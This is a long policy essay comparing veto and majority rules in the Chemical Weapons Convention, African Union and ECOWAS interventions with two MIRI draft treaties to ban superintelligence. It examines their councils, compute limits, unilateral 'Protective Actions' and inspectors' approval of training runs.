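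States also have less confrontational ways to raise a suspicion. A state can ask another for an explanation through the council, and the other state must answer within ten days. If someone may already have used chemical weapons, the OPCW can send investigators in under 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). China, Iran and Russia have argued that states must exhaust consultations before they demand a challenge inspection. The convention says only that they "should, whenever possible" try to resolve the matter first, which supports the European Union's view that consultation is optional. But India has compared an inspection to entering another person's house, which reflects a widespread feeling that demanding one is a hostile act.

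The United States has probably been reluctant to demand inspections mainly because it fears retaliation and the risk that an inspection might clear a guilty state, since both would worry even a government that was sure of its accusation. The voting rule addresses neither fear, because it only stops an undecided council from blocking an inspection that a government has already demanded. An AI treaty could let its own inspectors demand inspections, as well as governments. The inspectorate would have no laboratories for an accused state to inspect in return, though it would still depend on governments for money and intelligence.

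### How the Syrian question moved to The Hague

Even after a successful challenge inspection, the council still has to decide what to do about the findings. Governments disagreed about whether any international body should name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. In 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a joint UN-OPCW body to identify who carried out further attacks. It blamed Islamic State for some and the Syrian government for others, including a sarin attack in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people.

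In autumn 2017, Syria's ally Russia vetoed three attempts to extend the body's mandate. The mandate had an expiry date, so a single veto was enough to end the investigation. If the mandate had been open-ended, Russia would have needed nine votes and the consent of the other permanent members to end it.

| Date | Body | Proposal | For | Against | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Security Council | Extend the joint body's mandate | 11 | 2 | 9, with no veto | Vetoed |
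| 16 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend the mandate | 11 | 2 | 9, with no veto | Vetoed |
| 17 November 2017 | Security Council | Extend the mandate by 30 days | 12 | 2 | 9, with no veto | Vetoed |
| 27 June 2018 | Conference of the parties | Let the OPCW identify perpetrators | 82 | 24 | 71 | Adopted |
| 9 July 2020 | OPCW Executive Council | Set Syria a deadline to declare its weapons | 29 | 3 | 28 | Adopted |
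| 21 April 2021 | Conference of the parties | Suspend Syria's voting rights | 87 | 15 | 68 | Adopted |

After the attack on Douma in April 2018, twelve members of the Security Council voted to create a new investigative body, but Russia vetoed that too. Britain and its allies then took the question to the conference of all the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each party has one vote there, nobody has a veto, and a proposal passes if two thirds of those voting yes or no support it. The conference gave the OPCW the task of identifying the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. This came 222 days after the joint body's mandate ended.

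Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the parties would have to amend the convention to give the OPCW this power. Any single party can defeat an amendment by voting against it, so accepting the argument would have restored Russia's veto. Supporters replied that the convention already allows the conference to take the measures needed to ensure compliance. The conference's vote settled the matter in practice, although Russia continued to call the decision unlawful.

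Russia could not block the funding either. In November 2018 the parties voted 99 to 27 to approve a budget that included money for the new investigators.

The OPCW's team began work in June 2019. In April 2020 it concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks on one town in March 2017. According to HSToday, the Executive Council demanded that Syria stop using chemical weapons and cooperate, and expressed concern that Syria had not given the team access. The council also gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and production sites.

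That decision passed with one vote more than it needed. Such decisions need the support of two thirds of all council members, so the nine abstentions had the same effect as votes against. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object, but that default does not apply to decisions about what to do after the inspection.

Syria missed the deadline. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office in the OPCW. This was the first time the parties had punished a member in this way. The suspension came almost three and a half years after the last veto of 2017, and more than four years after the attacks the team had investigated.

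The change of forum produced an official finding of responsibility that Russia had tried to prevent, and evidence that prosecutors could use. It gave no one the power to enter Syrian bases or seize weapons. The conference can recommend collective measures to its members, but Russia and China had already vetoed binding sanctions on Syria over chemical weapons in the Security Council in February 2017. The investigators cannot take credit for ending the attacks, because Greengarden dates the most recent documented attack to April 2018, more than a year before they started work.

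An official finding that a company's AI system had caused an attack might affect the company more than a similar finding affected the Syrian government. Customers, insurers and courts could act on it even if the company's home state vetoed every measure in the Security Council. But the OPCW already had inspectors, laboratories and the legal authority of a treaty when governments turned to it in 2018. No comparable organisation exists for AI, and setting one up would probably take far longer than 222 days.

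The Syrian government kept inspectors away from its undeclared sites until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. The new government gave them access in 2025.

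## The African Union's right to intervene, which no member can veto

The African Union, an organisation of 55 states, has the right to send troops into a member country against its government's will, and no single government can veto the decision. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council threatened to use this right for the first time, against Burundi. Six weeks later, Africa's leaders dropped the plan without a vote.

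### Two thirds instead of a veto

Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act lets the Union intervene in a member state in "grave circumstances", which means war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. Article 4 also forbids individual members to interfere in each other's affairs, so the right belongs to the Union alone. A dangerous AI model would not justify intervention unless someone was using it to commit one of these crimes.

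Two bodies have to agree before the African Union can intervene in a country against its government's will. The African Union's *Protocol Relating to the Establishment of the Peace and Security Council* gives the council 15 elected members with equal rights. They look for consensus first, and if that fails, two thirds of those voting can decide. A member that is party to the conflict presents its case and then leaves the room. The council can send peacekeepers to a country that accepts them. If the government refuses, the council can only recommend intervention to the Assembly, where all the heads of state sit.

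An intervention needs a decision by the Assembly, which also tries for consensus but otherwise requires the votes of two thirds of all member states. The Union had 54 members in January 2016, so an intervention would have required 36 votes. The accused government can vote, so Burundi could have voted against, but to block the intervention it would have needed 18 other members to vote no, abstain or stay away.

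In the voting model used earlier, where members recognise 80% of real emergencies, the council would recommend action in 87% of them and the Assembly would approve nearly all of those recommendations. But if leaders who thought an intervention was justified kept quiet half the time, the Assembly would approve fewer than one in 10,000 recommendations.

### The ultimatum to Burundi

In April 2015 Burundi's president, Pierre Nkurunziza, decided to run for a third term, although the peace agreement that had helped end the country's civil war set a limit of two. Protests, a failed coup and a violent crackdown followed. On 11 December gunmen attacked three military posts in the capital, Bujumbura. The security forces reportedly rounded up and executed people they suspected of involvement. At least 87 people died, even by the government's count.

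The council's ambassadors met in Addis Ababa six days after the attack. Burundi held the chair that month, but its delegation had to leave for the discussion. The AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2015) authorised a force of up to 5,000 soldiers and police, for an initial six months, to protect civilians and help create the conditions for peace talks. Burundi had 96 hours to accept. If it refused, the council would recommend that the Assembly use Article 4(h).

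The council had therefore authorised a peacekeeping mission but only threatened a forcible one, as the Global Observatory's *Special Report* (2015) pointed out. The council had also not explicitly found that anyone had committed the crimes that permit intervention under Article 4(h).

The Union undermined its own threat almost at once. Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma chaired the African Union Commission, the organisation's permanent staff. On 19 December, two days before the ultimatum expired, she wrote to the UN that planning for the force assumed Burundi's consent. Ban (2015) forwarded her letter to the Security Council in *Letter dated 24 December 2015 from the Secretary-General*.

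Burundi's parliament rejected the force unanimously on 21 December, and Nkurunziza promised that every Burundian would fight it. In the *Security Council Press Statement on Situation in Burundi*, the UN Security Council's members welcomed the African council's meeting, but they passed no resolution backing the force.

### How the leaders dropped the plan

On 28 January 2016 Burundi won re-election to the Peace and Security Council with 38 votes, two more than would have been needed to authorise an intervention against it. Central Africa had only as many candidates as seats, so the vote is at best a rough guide to opinion. Still, one would not expect a government to win that many votes if most of the continent believed it was committing atrocities.

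The council met again the next day, this time at the level of heads of state. Dersso (2016), an inside account of the summit, reports that most members said nothing and that none argued for sending the force. Tanzania's foreign minister said that the violence had eased and that troops would wreck the peace talks. Yahya Jammeh, the president of the Gambia, promised to fight any deployment by force "tooth and nail". Chad and South Africa wanted to remove the references to military intervention from the draft decision. The AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2016) called it "premature" to send the force, 43 days after the ambassadors had authorised it.

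The Assembly discussed Burundi on 30 and 31 January with the Burundian delegation in the room. Idriss Déby, the president of Chad and the Assembly's new chairman, told the delegation that the Union could not force it to accept troops. The Assembly sent five African leaders to Bujumbura for talks instead.

No vote was ever held on Article 4(h). *In hindsight* (2016), an analysis of the episode, argues that the council's habit of seeking consensus comes close to requiring unanimity in practice, which gives doubters more weight than supporters. It suggests that the council vote more often. Voting might help in a closer case, but no member was willing to speak up for the force, so a vote would almost certainly have failed too.

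### Why the support was missing

Part of the explanation is that many governments had never really made the December decision. *The African Union and the Burundi Crisis*, a 2016 briefing by the International Crisis Group, describes how the Commission's staff usually write the council's decisions with little input from members. Ambassadors had 24 hours to clear the December text with their capitals, but one official told Crisis Group that only about a third of them had sent it home.

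The governments also doubted that the situation was grave enough. Williams (2016), in *Special Report, Part 2*, judged that by the end of January the situation probably did not justify forcible intervention, though 15 to 22 people were still dying each week. In 2017 a UN commission of inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that Burundian officials had committed crimes against humanity since April 2015. The legal condition may therefore have been met all along, but an invasion could still have killed more people than it saved.

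Finding 5,000 troops would have been hard in any case. The force was to come from the Eastern Africa Standby Force, a pool of units that countries in the region pledge for emergencies. Officially it could deploy within 14 days, but a Western diplomat told the Crisis Group that preparing a Burundi mission would take at least six months. Wilén and Williams (2018) note in *The African Union and coercive diplomacy* that some of the pledged units were Burundi's own, and that Rwanda's were politically unusable because Burundi accused Rwanda of arming Burundian rebels. Uganda and Kenya also already had more than 10,000 soldiers between them in Somalia. On 30 January the region's leaders authorised the standby force to go to Burundi only if Burundi agreed.

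Burundi also had about 5,000 soldiers in the African Union's mission in Somalia, as many as the Union proposed to send to Burundi. The European Union paid each of them about $828 a month, according to Williams, and the Burundian government kept $200 of that, or about $12 million a year in total. Expelling them would have hurt the government, but the African Union needed them in Somalia and feared that sending thousands of newly impoverished soldiers home would make the crisis worse.

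The Union could not have paid for the intervention either. Its budget for 2016 was $417 million, excluding peacekeeping, of which its members were due to contribute only about $170 million and foreign donors the rest. The council had asked the UN to fund the logistics of a mission with Burundi's consent, but UN support for an invasion would have been far more controversial.

Several leaders had a more personal reason to object, since they feared that the Union might use Article 4(h) against them. Yoweri Museveni of Uganda, who was mediating in Burundi, had been in power for 30 years. Rwanda had just changed its constitution to let its president stay until 2034. The Union had already declined to use Article 4(h) for military action in Darfur and Libya, where the violence was much worse.

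Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 4(h) creates a new exception to the UN Charter's ban on force, as Afronomicslaw explains. Wilén and Williams think an intervention would still have needed the Security Council's authority. If they are right, any permanent member of the Council can veto the African Union's use of force, even though no African Union member can.

The threat may still have done some good. Peace talks restarted on 28 December, and Burundi had no more killings on the scale of those on 11 and 12 December. Williams thinks the ultimatum plausibly deserves much of the credit, but says both sides may just have paused to see what foreign governments would do. The talks collapsed in July 2016.

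### The Gambia and Niger

A year after Jammeh promised to resist any forced deployment, West African troops entered his own country, the Gambia, to remove him. They came from the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), which then had 15 members. Under its 1999 security protocol, a council of member states can authorise military intervention by a two-thirds vote of those present. The grounds for intervention include the overthrow of an elected government. In practice, the heads of state took the main decisions on both the Gambia and Niger.

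Jammeh lost an election on 1 December 2016, conceded, and then changed his mind on 9 December. Eight days later ECOWAS leaders promised to take all necessary measures to enforce the result. The winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath of office on 19 January 2017 at the Gambian embassy in Senegal and asked for international help. Senegalese troops crossed the border that evening, then halted for last-minute talks. Jammeh flew into exile on 21 January after putting up little resistance.

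In Niger, the presidential guard detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, on 26 July 2023. ECOWAS acted faster this time. On 30 July it imposed sanctions and gave the soldiers a week to restore him or face possible military action. The deadline passed, and on 10 August the bloc's leaders activated their standby force, but it never entered Niger. ECOWAS lifted most of the sanctions in February 2024 with the junta still in power.

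| | Burundi, 2015–16 | The Gambia, 2016–17 | Niger, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who threatened force | African Union council | ECOWAS leaders | ECOWAS leaders |
| Who was to carry it out | East African standby force | Senegal, Nigeria, Ghana and others | ECOWAS standby force |
| Recognised leader's position | Refused | Asked for help | Asked for help, but a prisoner |
| UN Security Council | No resolution backing the force | Resolution supporting ECOWAS | No resolution backing force |
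| Result | Plan dropped after 43 days | Ruler left 35 days after the ECOWAS decision | No intervention |

Senegal surrounds the Gambia except on the coast, and the Senegalese government wanted Jammeh gone. ECOWAS assembled about 7,000 troops against an army of perhaps 2,500, whose commander said his men would not fight. Nigeria, the obvious country to lead an intervention in Niger, has a much larger army than Senegal but was fighting insurgents at home. Nigeria's Senate urged the president to use diplomacy instead. Niger is more than 100 times the size of the Gambia and had roughly ten times as many soldiers.

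Niger's junta also had allies in Mali and Burkina Faso, which were under military rule themselves and announced that they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war against them. ECOWAS had suspended both, so they could not vote against the intervention. All three countries left the bloc in January 2025. Outvoted members can threaten to fight a decision or leave, so a bloc that threatens force may lose the members it was trying to control.

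Barrow was in another country and could safely consent to the intervention. Bazoum also appealed for help, but his captors could have killed him if foreign troops had attacked. The African Union stopped recognising Jammeh as president, but in Niger's case it only took note of the plan to use force.

The Security Council's resolution on the Gambia was unanimous, but it supported political means first and did not explicitly authorise force, so Barrow's consent was probably the better legal basis for sending troops. Two cases are too few to establish which difference mattered most. The prospect of heavy fighting seems the best candidate, because ECOWAS had an elected president's appeal for help in both countries and held back in the one where it expected a war.

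### What remains after the veto is gone

Abolishing the veto by treaty removes one obstacle to intervention, but some government must still be willing and able to act. In Burundi, both the will and the ability were lacking. In Niger, several governments offered troops, but too few in the region would accept the risk. An AI treaty could reduce this problem by naming in advance who would carry out an order and who would pay, and by requiring ambassadors to have instructions from their capitals before they vote.

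All three interventions were aimed at people who controlled a country, whereas a company would have no army. A host state that has lost control of a model on its territory could invite other countries to help, as Barrow did. But if the host state protects the company, anyone trying to reach the servers by force would face the same difficulty as in Burundi or Niger. A host state such as the United States or China would also be far stronger than either.

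The African Union's Constitutive Act also lets the Assembly cut a defiant member's transport and communications links, which requires no soldiers, but the Union did not do this to Burundi either. A shortage of troops and money cannot explain why it left those links in place, so the governments' reluctance to punish one of their own was probably at least as important as the shortage.

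## Two draft treaties against superintelligence and who could act under them

The African Union could override Burundi's objections, but none of its members would supply the force. Two draft treaties linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, would instead let any member state attack a forbidden AI project without a vote and answer for it afterwards. Their councils would vote on inspections and sanctions.

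Both drafts would ban the development of artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The first draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published in September 2025. Its drafters admit that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues, four MIRI researchers, released the second draft in November 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

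In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would have capped the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system and created international bodies to enforce the cap. In August 2025, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) presented a working version of the MIRI text, which included an agency modelled on the IAEA.

The two MIRI drafts set the same main limits. Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that many. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must keep the chips in a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, 16 of these chips would need about four years to reach the training limit, while 10,000 would need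 56 hours. Most of the provisions in both drafts are therefore designed to find large collections of chips.

### Two councils

The first draft's Executive Council has 15 members. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the parties elect the other ten for two-year terms. Each member has one vote and most decisions need a majority, so the permanent members don't have the veto they hold on the Security Council. The second draft's council begins with two members, the United States and China. They decide by consensus, and each can veto any decision of the technical body that runs the treaty from day to day.

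| | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | 15 states, including the five permanent members | The United States and China, and any states that join them later |
| Votes needed for an inspection | A majority of the council | All members |
| If the council reaches no decision | No inspection, but any party may still act alone | The same |
| Who carries out the action | Inspectors, or the forces of any party that acts alone | The same |
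| Time | 24 hours from the council's decision to entry; no fixed wait before acting alone | The same |
| Possible targets | States, companies and anyone else, inside or outside the treaty | The same |

Scher and colleagues favour the smaller council because no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and because a council with few members can change the rules quickly as the technology changes. They also expect each power to insist on checking the other with its own intelligence services. The two governments would give up less autonomy by doing this in parallel than by relying on an international agency. Other powerful states could negotiate for seats.

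In the voting model used earlier, the first council would approve 99.6% of justified inspections and almost no needless ones. The second would approve 64% of justified inspections and 1% of needless ones. Adding members to the second council would make it approve even fewer justified inspections, because every member would have to agree.

The first council's advantage depends on its members attending and voting. An inspection needs eight votes, so if members who suspect a violation abstain half the time, the council approves only 21% of justified inspections. The draft also requires two thirds of the members to be present. Six governments that expected to lose, such as the five permanent members and one ally, could therefore block any decision by staying away, which would leave nine members present, one short of the quorum.

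The drafts also differ on who may change the treaty. Under the first, any party can block an amendment, but one that the council recommends takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Under the second, an amendment takes effect once the council agrees on it. Two governments could thus impose new duties on every other party, which may recommend amendments but not vote on them. Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as a protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules. It also makes the rules harder to tighten, since a government under pressure from its own AI companies could block a stricter limit.

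A government unhappy with the new duties could withdraw, but only after giving 12 months' notice and giving up its large chip clusters. The other parties could still attack it if it went on to develop superintelligence. Buchanan and Tullock would expect most governments to want a vote before they accepted such terms.

### Emergency powers and response times

Both drafts allow some action before the council acts. A Director-General, who heads the technical staff, may immediately tighten three kinds of limit if waiting would pose a security risk: the amount of computing power allowed in training, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

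Suppose a new training method achieves with 10²³ operations what used to take 10²⁴. The Director-General could lower the limit the same day, and every project above the new limit would have to stop. Under the first draft, the council would have 24 hours to seek consensus on keeping the new limit, and could then adopt it by a majority of those voting. Under the second, the new limit would stay in force only if the United States and China both agreed.

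The second draft may not guarantee even the 30 days. MIRI describes the emergency changes as effective for that time "unless the Council objects", and the draft lets each council member veto the technical body's decisions. It seems, then, that the United States could cancel the lower limit immediately to save an American company's project. The same veto seems to apply if the technical body orders a pause in a training run that shows worrying capabilities. The first draft gives individual members no such veto.

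An accusation against a particular country takes longer. Any party may raise a concern with another party, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining party can go to the council, which may ask the technical staff for evidence or order an inspection. Scher and colleagues halved the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an explanation, and they accept that five may still be too long. In five days, 10,000 H100 chips at half speed could do twice as much computing as the treaty permits for a training run.

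A party that already has good evidence can skip the exchange and ask for an inspection directly. Once the council agrees, the host state must open the site within 24 hours, much faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the meantime, officials may search vehicles and people leaving the site. But both drafts reverse the convention's default by requiring the council to approve an inspection before it goes ahead.

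The accused state has other ways to obstruct. It and its accuser must both accept the inspectors, so it could reject everyone proposed, as Russia and China did for the Iran sanctions panel. Lists of inspectors that all sides approved in advance would limit this problem. A party can also refuse any inspection beyond 20 a year unless the council raises the limit, which under the second draft again requires the consent of both powers.

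### Protective Actions

The drafts do not require the council's permission for the most drastic measures, so its voting rules matter less. These measures come under "Protective Actions" in *Article XII*, which has nearly the same wording in both drafts. A state would use the article as follows.

1. It must have "credible evidence" that a state, company or other actor is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty's limits, or is about to.
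2. Unless the matter is urgent, it first tries other means, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
3. It may then sabotage the project through a cyber operation, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must not serve as a pretext for conquest or regime change.
4. It publishes a statement of what it is attacking, why, and under what conditions it will stop. It can delay the statement for security reasons.
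5. It stops when the treaty's authorities certify that the forbidden work has ended, when the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the equipment, or when it decides for itself that the danger has passed.
6. The council reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted.

Any one party can start using force without a vote. The rules on majority and consensus apply only to the review, which is the last step, and if the council is deadlocked then, the attack stands.

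Scher and colleagues explain that treaties often leave this kind of enforcement implicit. They spell it out because they think clear threats deter better, and because a written rule can also limit force. They cite the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iran in June 2025. They think states would do such things with or without a treaty, so it is better to have rules for them. This is a fair argument for using Article XII to restrain force, but a weaker one for using it to authorise force, since some governments that would otherwise have hesitated might feel entitled to attack.

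The trigger is also easier to meet than it sounds, because both drafts presume an intention to build a machine capable of destroying humanity whenever an unauthorised project exceeds the training limits. That intention would otherwise be very hard to prove. A company that secretly trained a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would therefore count as trying to build superintelligence, even if it only wanted a better chatbot. This makes the evidence simpler to judge, as the ban on unlicensed plants did in the Baruch Plan, but most of the projects caught this way would probably be harmless.

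However, Article XII might not cover the kind of emergency this discussion began with. If the Canadian company's model had stayed within the training limits, or predated the treaty, its attacks on Japanese hospitals would not obviously amount to developing or deploying superintelligence, so Japan would have no clear right to use Protective Actions against the servers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concentrates on training, and that controlling what finished models do would require more invasive measures.

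### What a review can do

Reviewing an attack afterwards has a great advantage over requiring permission first because it doesn't delay action when time is short. It can also deter states from acting on false alarms if they expect to be penalised for mistakes. If the council finds that an attack was unjustified, it may impose extra monitoring on the attacker, require it to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or even recommend Protective Actions against it.

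Whether a state that attacks a harmless project needs to fear condemnation depends on the draft. Under the first, the attacker has at most one of the council's 15 votes, and the council also reports its review to a conference of all the parties. If the members judge honestly and as accurately as in the voting model, they will nearly always condemn such an attack. Under the second draft, the United States and China must both find that the project was harmless. On the same assumptions, they both do so 81% of the time when a third state carried out the attack.

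If one of the two powers carried out the attack itself, the chance of a finding against it is probably zero. The second draft requires consensus for all "proactive" council decisions, a term it does not define, and does not require interested members to abstain. Either power could therefore apparently block a finding against itself, although the text does not say so directly. Each power might also be able to veto the certificate that would end its own attack, because it can veto the technical body's decisions. The two states with the most powerful means of attack would then escape the real review that smaller states would face.

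Even a fair review cannot undo the destruction of a data centre or the deaths of people inside it. It also doesn't settle what the attacked state may do in the meantime. The parties promise not to retaliate against "measured" Protective Actions, but the attacked state may not agree that a missile strike was measured. A state outside the treaty has not made that promise.

If ten states could each act alone to disable a foreign data centre, and each independently suspected 10% of harmless projects, about 65% of harmless projects would be wrongly suspected by at least one state. Far fewer would be attacked, because most states would not start a war on a suspicion. The drafts also set a higher threshold for action by requiring that force be a last resort, much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend for situations in which anyone may act. But neither draft defines "credible evidence", and the acting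 state is the first to judge it. The United States and Britain considered their evidence of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction credible in 2003, but nobody found the stockpiles after the invasion.

Letting any state act can still be the right rule for someone who shares MIRI's fears. In the five-member model, one vote should be enough to authorise intervention when a missed danger is more than about 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and human extinction is easily that much worse than the loss of a few buildings in a small country.

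The best voting rule changes if the target country has nuclear weapons. A note in the first draft compares the danger of a superintelligence outside the treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. If one in every hundred strikes on harmless American or Chinese data centres led to such an exchange, a missed danger would be only about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the best rule would require three votes of five. If every such strike led to one, the best rule would require four. These numbers are as rough as the model, but they suggest that the drafts should not have the same rule for every target.

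### Three targets

**A company in a small state outside the treaty.** The council would have little to do, because a state that has not joined need not admit inspectors or answer questions. The parties would refuse to sell the state chips and could restrict its trade. If the company went on training a forbidden model, any party could attack it. Article XII covers a "State or other actor", so the attacker could target the company alone, though missiles would still hit the state's territory. Beyond the general rule that force is a last resort, the drafts would not require the attacker to ask the host government to shut the company down first. That government could not file a complaint about misuse of Protective Actions, because only parties can.

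Both drafts treat the small state under attack the same way until the review. Under the first draft, a council conducts the review, and some of its ten elected members may sympathise with the state. Under the second, the United States and China conduct it, though one of them may have ordered the attack.

**A secret project in an ordinary member state.** Suppose Japan learns that Brazil, a party to the treaty, is hiding a cluster of chips. Under the first draft, Japan needs eight votes for an inspection, and Brazil may vote against it if it sits on the council. Under the second, Brazil has no vote, but Japan needs both powers to agree. China will block the inspection if it cares more about its trade with Brazil than about the chips.

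If inspectors do find the cluster, the council can demand that Brazil hand it over, but neither draft provides a standing force to collect it. If Brazil refused, the council would have to call on its members for sanctions or Protective Actions and depend on some of them to respond. The African Union's plan for Burundi failed at this point. A commentary on the first draft, *Article XI*, adds that the council could refer its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and to the Security Council, where the permanent members would again have vetoes.

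Brazil is still the easiest of the three targets. It has accepted the limits, promised to admit inspectors and agreed not to retaliate against measured action. It also has much to lose by leaving, because it could no longer buy AI chips.

**A project in the United States or China.** Under the first draft, the United States would have one vote on the council, which could order an inspection in California over American objections and find the country in breach. If the United States refused to admit the inspectors, the other members would have to decide whether to impose sanctions on the world's largest economy. It is hard to imagine the United States or China ratifying this, for the same reasons that they would not accept a narrower veto in the Security Council.

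Article X of the second draft requires "consensus of the Executive Council" for an inspection and makes no exception when a council member is the suspect. Either power could therefore apparently block an inspection of itself, though the draft does not discuss this. It could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the treaty and a call for sanctions.

Other provisions narrow this gap. Declared data centres in both countries would be monitored continuously without a vote, and larger training runs would need approval from both countries' inspectors. The technical body would have to give both governments everything it learns. Each power would also watch the other with satellites and spies, and would promise not to interfere with the other's surveillance. Scher and colleagues think that a site with more than 10,000 H100 chips would usually be detectable from above by its size, power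 lines and heat.

However, satellite images do not always show what is inside a building. Aluminium smelters use about as much electricity as some data centres, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to make sure that nobody had converted one into a data centre. If American satellites found a suspicious smelter in China, China could refuse to let inspectors visit it.

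Article XII, however, applies to parties as well as outsiders and is not subject to the veto. The United States would be unable to get the council to approve an inspection of the smelter, but the treaty would let it bomb the building if it had credible evidence. The narrow veto that would best prevent a war between great powers would do the reverse, blocking the air strike and permitting the inspection. The threat of a strike might make China more willing to allow an inspection, but it might also lead China to conclude that an American attack was coming and to prepare its own.

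### Objections and replies

The most common objection to the drafts is that countries that stay out could still build superintelligence and overtake those that stopped. MIRI replies that the outsiders would not have the hardware. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies could cut off the supply, and the outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out. The coalition could also offer members access to its computers and help poorer members with the costs.

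This reply is strong for the first few years, when most interventions could consist of refusing to sell something, but it weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two thirds each year, which is why the drafts also ban research. MIRI thinks a rogue state would need many years to make up for its lack of chips by improving algorithms.

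A second objection is that some governments will refuse. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, argues that no leader who understood the danger would want to build superintelligence, since it would kill them too. It suggests that critics are picturing a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of death, a gamble some reckless government might take. If one did, it argues, a united coalition could threaten force, and even war would be justified to save humanity.

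But if governments disagree about the odds, they will also disagree about when to intervene. The American government has already rejected global regulation of AI at the Security Council, so one of the two founding members is far from holding the beliefs the treaty presupposes. The reply also cites the American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for this kind of enforcement, but the precedent is not encouraging. Scher was more careful in his talk, saying he did not yet know how effective the strikes had been.

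Abecassis, another co-author of the second draft, presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. This explains why rivals might accept a right to use force that they would never grant an ordinary inspectorate. But the agreement then depends heavily on both powers seeing the same threat. Each is also the other's most likely target, so mistrust between them is more dangerous to this coalition than to an alliance against a third party.

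Some critics think the second draft is too permissive because it lets countries keep their chips. A government that broke the agreement could then move fast and leave others little time to stop it. If everyone destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept this trade-off because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI, and they trust monitoring to give enough warning. They do not spell out how this choice affects the voting rules. A council with ten years of warning could debate for months and require a high voting threshold, but if states had only a few weeks, they would be tempted to skip the council and use Article XII.

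Others worry about authoritarianism, since the treaty would have governments track researchers and concentrate computing power in monitored sites. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers and multilateral controls as safeguards. The second draft's council is not a very convincing example of multilateral control, because it has only two members and no outside body would review their conduct.

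Scher acknowledged in his talk that small data centres and secret research would be hard to find. He worried that the United States and China might each hide some chips and a few leading scientists from inspectors, and that neither could be sure the other had not. A council that needs both governments' consent would struggle to resolve such suspicions.

He also feared the treaty might come too late. As long as people do most AI research, a state can look for evidence of a forbidden project by interviewing researchers and watching where they work. Once AI systems do most of it, inspectors would have to work out what the models in each data centre were being used for, which is much harder to see from outside. "Credible evidence" would then often mean a guess about what a computer was calculating, and a state that could act alone would have to decide whether to start a war on the basis of that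 guess.

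## Chips and training runs that need approval in advance

The second MIRI draft lets either the United States or China veto an inspection or a large training run. Vetoing an inspection protects a suspect project, while vetoing a training run stops it from going ahead. The effects are opposite because an AI system keeps running unless intervention is authorised, but a large training run cannot start without approval.

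Suppose five governments must all approve a system before it may run. As in the voting model used earlier, each approves a dangerous system with probability 0.2 and a harmless one with probability 0.9. All five then approve a dangerous system 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵) and a harmless one 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so at least one government blocks 41% of harmless systems. If all five instead had to agree to stop a system, 67% of dangerous systems would keep running.

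A veto on development also works better when a member has a stake in the outcome. If the operator's home state always approves, a dangerous system still goes ahead only 0.16% of the time, because any of the other four members can refuse. But a single rival can block every harmless system by always refusing. A veto on action is therefore most useful to a government with something to hide, while a veto on development is most useful to one that wants to hold back a competitor.

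### Two inspectors at the site

Under Article IV of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, anyone who wants to train a model with more than 10²² floating-point operations must first give the treaty's technical body the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, must then approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Sixteen H100 chips could reach 10²² operations in one to two weeks. The inspectors mainly decide on runs between that threshold and 10²⁴ operations, where the treaty's ban begins.

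If the inspectors judge as accurately as the members in the voting model, they stop 96% of dangerous runs and 19% of harmless ones. If the American inspector always approves an American company's run, the Chinese inspector still stops 80% of the dangerous ones.

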